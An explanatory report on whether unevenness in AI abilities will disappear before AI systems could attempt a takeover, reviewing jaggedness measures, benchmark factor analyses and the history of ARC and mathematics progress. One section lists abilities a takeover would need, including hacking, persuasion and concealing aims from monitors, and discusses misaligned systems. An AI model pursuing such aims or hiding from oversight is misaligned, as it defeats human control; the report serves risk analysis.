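# Will AI capability gaps close before AI systems become capable of takeover?

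## What are capability gaps, and why would a takeover depend on them?

Today's AI systems have very uneven abilities. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He found it with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In the same month Google researchers published a test with questions such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several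 companies get this question wrong, and Claude Fable 5.2 failed about one try in fifteen across the whole test, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026).

AI systems often do well at tasks people find very hard, such as advanced mathematics, and fail at tasks people find easy, such as counting mugs. This unevenness matters to one of the larger worries about AI, that it might one day take control away from people. AI systems could not do so now, partly because they are bad at some of the things an attempt would require. It is unclear how long that will remain true.

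### Profiles, weak spots and floors

A capability profile is a record of how well a system does on each of many abilities, usually next to how well people do. The result depends heavily on which abilities are chosen. Psychologists' theories of intelligence offer ten or twenty broad headings, while the European Commission's catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) warns that too short a list can hide important weaknesses. A very long list will nearly always include something the system does badly.

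Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also propose a way to put numbers on a profile. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The result is the model's distance above or below the average person, in units of human spread. Extreme values would swamp everything else, so the method cuts them off at a limit such as +3 and −3. Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On a competition mathematics exam it scored 13.2 against an average of 6.24 for the human contestants, with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives +1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives −1.02. The "jaggedness index"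 is the standard deviation of these z values across all the tasks, here 1.50. (Two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The example only illustrates the method.)

Jaggedness is how uneven a system's capabilities are relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. People are also better at some things than others, and Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth if it is strong and weak in the same areas as people. AI systems look jagged because their strengths and weaknesses are in different areas. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models.

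A pocket calculator beats everyone at long multiplication but cannot read. If it scored +3 on multiplication and −3 on reading, its jaggedness index would be 3, the maximum. A system exactly two standard deviations better than people at everything would score zero, as would one exactly two standard deviations worse at everything.

A weak spot, or capability gap, is an ability in which a system falls well below people although it matches or beats them elsewhere. A system that scores +3 in mathematics and +1 in reading images has a jagged profile, with an index of 1, but no weak spot, because people do neither task better. Weak spots can therefore disappear while jaggedness remains, and weak spots, rather than jaggedness itself, could get in the way of a takeover.

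A system's capability floor is its level on the abilities where it is worst. Morris and colleagues suspect that a system needs some minimum of memory or planning before great strength in, say, mathematics has much effect on the world. A low floor often reflects poor reliability, meaning that the system can sometimes do a task but doesn't succeed consistently across repeated tries and small changes to it.

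### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation in 1988, when he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had an immense time to perfect seeing and moving but very little to work on abstract thought, so the older skills feel effortless even though they are intricate. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

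Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. If that is right, the paradox cannot predict which tasks will be hard for AI next.

The current vocabulary for capability gaps dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants. Some worked without AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results. On a product-innovation exercise, consultants with GPT-4 worked roughly 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% better. On a brand-strategy case whose decisive clue was in interview notes, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared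 with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the prompting lesson. Consultants who got it wrong with GPT-4 had trusted a plausible analysis that missed the clue. The researchers called the boundary between tasks where GPT-4 helped and tasks where it hurt a "jagged technological frontier", and the consultants had no obvious way to tell which side of it a task was on.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. His example was a model failing to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it before. Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted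 in Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*).

### What a takeover would require

A takeover here means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions and people can no longer reverse that control. Software that chooses a company's suppliers does not meet this definition if the company can switch it off next month. The worry is mainly about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

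This report is also mainly about agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, over many steps to finish a task. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents' abilities are also uneven, even within one line of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes later OpenAI measurements in which agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

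Takeover scenarios usually assume that the systems involved have most of these abilities:

- long planning, which means pursuing a goal over weeks or years and across several fields at once
- hacking, or breaking into computer systems
- persuasion, so that people help or at least stay out of the way
- research, above all into AI itself, which could make the system or its successors stronger
- concealment of aims and actions from the people who monitor the system
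- recovery from errors, since some steps in any long plan will go wrong

Whether an attempt would need all six is disputed. Morris and colleagues hold that complex catastrophic actions rarely depend on a single narrow skill. They suggest that a very jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a plan across several fields unless people bridge its gaps, which arguably makes a loss of control less likely than with an agent with more even abilities. They present this as a matter for future research. They also warn that a system with superhuman coding skill and little grasp of context could cause accidents or be misused. A gap that hinders a takeover may therefore do nothing to prevent other kinds of harm.

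One weakness can hold back a system that is superhuman at other tasks. Mollick describes a peaceful example in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. A research team used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to reproduce and update twelve large reviews of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of about twelve working years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or e-mail scientists for unpublished data. Although these omissions caused less than 1% of the errors, a person still had to finish the job.

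But access to e-mail is easy to grant, and a system that lacks an ability might use a tool, another model or a hired person to supply it. The important threshold is therefore the takeover-relevant level, meaning the level of ability, counting available workarounds, at which a takeover attempt would have a serious chance of success.

### Two dates and three outcomes

The timing of a serious takeover risk depends on two dates. The first is when AI systems' strongest abilities become good enough that a takeover attempt could succeed if no weakness got in its way. The second is when the weaknesses that would spoil an attempt are gone or have been worked around. A serious chance of takeover requires both conditions, so it begins at the later date.

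Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems gain the dangerous strengths in 2028 and lose the last weakness that would undermine a takeover attempt in 2031. During those three years, the systems would be powerful, but their unreliability would still make a takeover attempt likely to fail. This period is the protective window. If the weaknesses disappeared before the strengths arrived, there would be no such window, and only the missing strengths would limit the danger. In practice, the timing would vary between systems, and the chance of a successful takeover would rise gradually.

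The weak spots could develop in three ways. First, they might persist. Mollick expects jaggedness to last and gives memory as an example. Language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, and companies may find this harder to fix than they expect. AI systems could then far exceed people in some respects without ever quite covering the range of things people do.

Capability gaps might instead close gradually. Mollick discusses a drawing by Tomas Pueyo in which the edge of AI ability keeps its ragged shape but moves steadily outward, while human ability stays roughly where it is. Eventually the system is better than any human even at the tasks it does worst.

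Capability gaps might also close abruptly. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electrical systems, used the term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back everything around it. Mollick gives an AI example from late 2025, when models could already pick out the content for a slide presentation but image generators were too poor to draw the slides. Then Google released a much better generator, Nano Banana Pro, and several kinds of visual work became possible at once. Mollick expects little warning before such jumps. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably endure, but they mention the more drastic possibility that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning at whatever it lacked and so remove every remaining deficit.

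Capability gaps could close at different speeds. The protective window ends only when the last gap that would make a takeover attempt fail has closed.

Much of the disagreement about which outcome to expect concerns training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check. For example, a model makes many attempts at a coding problem, the program tests each one, and the training adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the successful ones. No person has to grade the answers, so developers can do this on a very large scale wherever a good automatic check exists. Such checks exist for mathematics and programming, but mostly not for long negotiations. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that this kind of training makes profiles more jagged, because it pushes hard towards specific goals.

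Transfer is improvement on tasks a system was not trained on, caused by training on others. For example, practice at proving theorems might also make a model better at noticing its own mistakes in a business plan. Strong transfer would let developers remove weak spots they had never looked for, while with little transfer, each gap would need its own data and training. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) observes that one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI. Mitchell cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in autumn 2025 that the problem has no easy fix because models "just generalize dramatically worse than people."

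## Are AI capability profiles becoming more even?

If AI systems are losing their weak spots, newer models should have more even profiles than older ones. There is a little direct evidence of this. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues fell from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Studies that compare models with one another rather than with people have found other patterns. One found that AI abilities began to diverge in 2024, while several others found that nearly all abilities rise together. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the studies measure different things.

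### What the jaggedness index can show

The index is the standard deviation of a model's z values across all tasks, after clipping at a limit C, such as 3:

J = √[ ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N ]

Here z₁ to z_N are the clipped values for the N tasks, and z̄ is their average. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between their values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's values of +1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles are 3.01 apart, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics (a value of +2.29) and 75% on the puzzles (+0.47). Those values are 1.82 apart, so its J is 0.91. The newer model improved on both tasks, but its value rose about five times as much on the puzzles.

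The profile has only two tasks, so adding a third can reverse the result. If it also included counting objects in pictures, and both Gemini models were two standard deviations below people at it, the index would be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one. Gemini would have become slightly more jagged.

The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores compare them with contestants who are good at mathematics, whereas the puzzle scores use a broader group. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the +3 limit in mathematics, and the two indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. A model with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, and could reach zero only by doing worse in mathematics, because the mathematics test leaves more room above the human average than the puzzles do.

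Clipping causes a different problem. The table illustrates it with a hypothetical system's abilities over three years, measured in human standard deviations.

| Year | Mathematics | Coding | Vision | Spread without clipping | Index with C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +2 | −1 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 2 | +6 | +4 | +1 | 2.05 | 0.94 |
| 3 | +12 | +8 | +3 | 3.68 | 0 |

The gap between the system's best and worst abilities keeps growing, and the unclipped spread more than doubles. Yet the index falls to zero, because by the third year every ability has reached the limit and counts as equal. The same will happen to any system that improves enough at everything, however uneven its abilities are above the limit. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a human reference point such as the 99.9th percentile.

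Clipping is arguably sensible for questions about takeover, since people could hardly exploit the difference between +3 and +12. But with clipping, a falling index may mean only that the low scores have risen, and looking at the low scores directly would be simpler.

### Did AI abilities drift apart after 2024?

Good human scores are scarce. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, found only two to four data points for most groups of people when it collected scores for *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. Researchers therefore often examine whether a model that beats other models at one thing also tends to beat them at the rest, since this requires no human data.

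The usual tool is principal component analysis. It treats each model as a point on a graph, with one axis for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions). If the models that do well in mathematics also do well in coding and science, the points lie close to a straight line, and a model's position along that line predicts most of its scores. This line is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is the portion of the differences between models that it explains. A share of 100% would mean that one number predicts every score, while four completely unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 25%.

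Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For people, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same general factor in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, using scores from 14 benchmarks. The comparison over time could use only four of those benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming exercises.

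| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the labs were improving their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so the models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Then the labs began to specialize. Some models also started reasoning at length before answering, which helped more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts.

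Even the 64% is above the human range, but I wouldn't read much into that, because four text-only benchmarks cover much less ground than a full set of psychological tests.

 

The fall to 64% is based on only four models. Four points can line up or scatter by chance, and Krakauer notes that the usual significance test does not work on so few. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have scores. Some benchmarks had also become too easy. Once most new models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences between them are partly noise, which weakens the test's correlation with other benchmarks.

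A more reliable comparison adds a graduate-level science test and uses seven models from each of the two middle periods. In this comparison, the share falls from 92% to 77%. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, so crowding near the top of the scale may again explain part of the drop. When Krakauer pools all the models, adding them in order of release, the share on the original four benchmarks never drops below 90%.

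Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. After Krakauer subtracts the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks, the average correlation between the remainders is −0.24. But the subtraction would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 even without trade-offs, because the five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so when one is high the others have to be lower.

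Such studies are limited in a more basic way in what they can show about weak spots, because the first component's share of the variance measures how models differ from each other, not how uneven any one model is. For example, three hypothetical models might score 90, 95 and 100 in mathematics and 30, 35 and 40 at counting objects. Their scores lie on a straight line, so the first component explains 100% of the variance, yet each model has a 60-point gap. A falling share means that models are specializing in different things, but each could still be moving closer to the human pattern.

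### The case for one general factor

Other researchers treat the general factor as strong enough to build a scale on. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. No model has scores on every benchmark, but the method can compare models with no benchmarks in common because other models have scores on both old and new ones. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

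The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

A single number predicts a model's benchmark scores rather well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and the prediction errors have a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

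Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of similar data. The first component explained about half the variance. Models scored high on another component, much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise, if they were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

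Studies with other data also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026) did the most careful of these analyses in *One Capability or Many?*, fixing the hypotheses in advance and using a leaderboard from July 2026. The data cover 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning effort, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but considers only the variance that the benchmarks share. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of this shared variance.

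Part of this correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, so even unrelated abilities will correlate if a study mixes old models with new ones. Similarly, across a whole primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because both grow with age, but the link is much weaker within one class. To remove the effect of time, Zhu worked out how much each benchmark score typically rises with release date, and analysed only how far each model lay above or below that trend.

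The first factor's share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per effort setting, the drop was 24 points. Krakauer made the same kind of correction on five benchmarks, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. A large common factor remains in both studies. The correction may also remove too much, since release date is a proxy for better data and training methods, which are real causes of general improvement.

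Zhu's data give no sign that abilities kept drifting apart after 2024. If they had, the common factor should be much weaker in Zhu's data than in Krakauer's last period, but the nearest equivalent to Krakauer's 64% is 79%, before any correction for date. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ.

It is less clear how many smaller factors there are besides the large one. When Zhu compared the factors with those in random data, only the large one passed the test. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a simple average did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three or eight factors, depending partly on the rule for deciding which to keep.

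Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons for a strong common factor, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. One underlying ability might drive performance on tasks that look unrelated, which would mean strong transfer. Or developers might be improving many abilities separately because customers want them all.

### Putting people on the same scale

Neither a common factor nor a rising index shows where models fall below people. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) notes that Epoch's scale measures how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for humans. That analysis found that Claude's lag in mathematics may be narrowing relative to other models. But Epoch's separate scales for mathematics and software cannot show whether the two fields are converging over time, because the method makes all the domain scales rise at the same overall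 pace, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but hard for AI, so the method rated them highly. Experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. To get a believable ranking, the researchers had to remove eight benchmarks, the ones most likely to reveal AI's weaknesses.

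*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the earlier single scale with four. In late August 2026, the best models were above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On agent tasks, they were about level with skilled generalists, meaning educated people working outside their own field. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

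The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on recent models, so the human lead on it is weak evidence about those models. Only 6% of the possible scores exist across the whole dataset, and in four of the ten runs of the analysis, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. Models have since improved on such puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer puzzle benchmark.

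### Three things "more even" can mean

A profile can become more even because its floor rises, because its spread shrinks, or because fewer abilities remain below human level. These changes can happen separately. In the invented example, the floor rose from −1 to +1 between the first and second years and the last weak spot disappeared, but the unclipped spread grew. If vision had instead gone from −3 to −1, the floor would have risen just as much, but no weak spot would have disappeared. The spread could also shrink because a strong ability got worse, without any weak ability improving.

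There is fairly good evidence that AI models' weakest abilities are improving. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* uses 16,108 questions, each rated for difficulty on 18 abilities. A model's level on an ability is roughly the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. Because the ratings belong to the questions, adding other models to the comparison does not change a model's level. Among 21 models, the best scores rose on every ability the analysis tracked, with no sign of a plateau. If this continues, even the lowest abilities will eventually pass the best humans, even if the profile stays uneven. However, the questions are text-only, and the data include no Claude models and no tasks for agents, so some of the most likely weak spots are missing.

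The spread is much harder to measure, because capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in ability, or the opposite. Suppose a model's success rate goes from 90% to 99% at coding and from 50% to 75% at counting objects. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 40 to 24. But the model used to fail five times as often at counting as at coding, and now it fails twenty-five times as often. Whether its profile has become more even depends on whether one measures the gap in percentage points or as a ratio of failure rates.

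Counting the abilities on which a model scores below humans avoids this difficulty, because a lower score is lower in any unit. But it requires choosing which people to compare the model with and which abilities to count. For a takeover, the relevant abilities are those an AI system would need in an attempt and whose absence it could not work around.

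## How did the weak spots in competition mathematics and abstract puzzles close?

At the start of 2024, language models were poor at olympiad mathematics and nearly hopeless at a kind of visual puzzle that most people can do without training. By the end of 2026 they were no longer weak at either, mainly because companies changed how they trained and ran their models, a change that began to show in autumn 2024. Several well-informed people had predicted much slower progress.

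### Five slow years on ARC

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help much. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

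Computers did much worse. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024 the record was only about 34%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers had meanwhile scaled up their base language models, which learn only by predicting text, by a factor of more than 10,000. Those models did even worse than the search programs. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contests.

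*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes how a contest with more than $1 million in prizes raised the record from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The best entries kept training their models during the test, using the examples in each new puzzle. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the six-attempt run cost $26 per puzzle and the 1,024-attempt run cost $4,560, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the history as five years of incremental progress followed by a six-month breakthrough.

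The headline score is slightly weaker evidence of a breakthrough than it appears, because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model, and it scored 53% at medium effort. But other systems were also making progress, and by December 2024 a combination of many low-compute contest entries could reach 81%.

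### From school contests to open problems

Models improved more in mathematics than on abstract puzzles before the weak spots closed. In 2022 Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on mathematical text, solved about half the problems in a collection from American high-school contests. The best model a year earlier had solved about 7%. But models still did poorly on harder contests. GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students.

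In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which averaged 74% on the same exam with one attempt per question. In December OpenAI reported 96.7% for o3. The exam went from very hard for AI to nearly useless as a test within about four months.

FrontierMath is a much harder set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, ranging from difficult undergraduate work to research level. When it came out in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. The next month, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* noted that no other model had reached double digits. As with ARC, the released version of o3 scored lower, at about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

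The International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in all. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, but neither solved the last of the six problems.

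School contests can no longer measure how good the best models are at mathematics, because late-2026 models have moved well beyond them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best-known example. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about covering each link of a network exactly twice with closed loops. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions a proof from OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move when something pushes on them.

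### Reasoning and model size

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way often check a step or abandon an approach that is failing.

The second change is more computation per question. Once a model can make good use of a long chain of reasoning, a developer can let it write more, or have it make many attempts and take the most common answer. This can raise a model's score without further training. o3 gained 12 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 when it used 172 times as much computation, a real but very inefficient gain. ARC Prize had already found that o1's accuracy also rose with more computation.

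Neither change requires a bigger model, and size alone had done very little for ARC scores. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason first. Very small models can also do surprisingly well. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that improves its answer over repeated passes. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored zero. This shows that the puzzles do not require a large model, but it is little guide to building a general one, because the network does nothing except puzzles like these.

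Model size probably still matters indirectly. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning works reliably only in areas where the underlying model already has enough knowledge, and larger models trained on more text contain more knowledge. Minerva's results in 2022 also suggest that scale and better data were enough for considerable progress in mathematics. Reasoning training seems to have helped models make much better use of the knowledge they already had.

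### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need about five minutes for each puzzle. The released o3 scored under 3% at the settings ARC Prize could test fully, so the gap between people and models was large again.

This time the gap narrowed in stages. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Late that year Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, and 54% inside a program from the company Poetiq that made it repeatedly check and revise its solutions. The program raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% in December 2025 for about half that price. Faisal reports that a year later four contest teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and the best scored 91.25%.

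ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a coloured grid and has a handful of possible moves, with no instructions and no stated goal. It has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then do it over several levels. The score for a level depends on how many moves the player needs:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

A model that uses twice as many moves as the human reference player therefore earns 25%, and the test stops it at about five times as many. A model that finished every level just before that limit would score around 4%. The best score at release was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6, so the models were finishing almost no levels. Newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

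By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's researchers found that the test software was deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves from the record as it grew. When OpenAI turned on two general settings that kept the reasoning and summarized older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

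GPT-6 Astra nearly closed the remaining gap on abstract puzzles in September. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With those features, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so remembering what it had learned mattered far more than thinking longer about each move. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

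AI systems solved the three versions at very different speeds. The table uses 85%, the contests' grand prize threshold for the grid puzzles, as a rough mark for all three.

| Test | Released | Early score | Above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | December 2024 (o3) | about five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 3% (o3) | by December 2026 (contest entries) | at most 20 months |
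| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features) | about six months |

The sequence is a weak basis for predicting that the next test will last only two months. Reasoning models didn't exist for most of the time ARC-AGI-1 was unsolved, but they were already available when the later versions were released. Far more people also worked on the later versions. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the two 2026 contests drew 8,466 between them. With the standard software, nobody has yet reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3. After almost nine months, the highest score is Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

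### What people had predicted

The foundation behind ARC has published its expectations for years. In its report on the 2024 contest, it treated the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence "that the solution does not yet exist." The o3 result came about two weeks later. It didn't strictly contradict the report, because the prize required a cheap, open solution and o3 was neither. But if anyone took the report as evidence that AI could not yet do the puzzles, that conclusion was out of date before the end of the year.

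In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that AI needed only engineering to reach the required accuracy on the grid puzzles, but still needed "fundamental science and new ideas" to solve them efficiently. Their judgement about accuracy held up well, but the one about efficiency looks wrong. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, running offline for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single component.

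Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation also expected models to need many more moves than people, even in games they could win. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human reference on 96% of levels. The foundation now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

Forecasts in mathematics were also too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on the high-school contest problems by June 2022. Their median forecast was 12.7%, and the actual best score was 50.3%. Around the same time Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, published their odds of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Both have spent years worrying about powerful AI, so their low odds did not come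 from dismissing it.

When FrontierMath appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its problems to stay too hard for AI for at least several years. AI scored 25% a month later, but this is weaker evidence against his forecast than it looks, because he had commented on some of the hardest problems and the full set includes easier ones.

ARC Prize did better when it predicted the limits of a model that already existed. In December 2024 it warned that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to below 30%, and the released version of o3 scored under 3% on that test. It may be easier to predict what an existing model will fail at than how long the failure will last.

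### Will today's weak spots go the same way?

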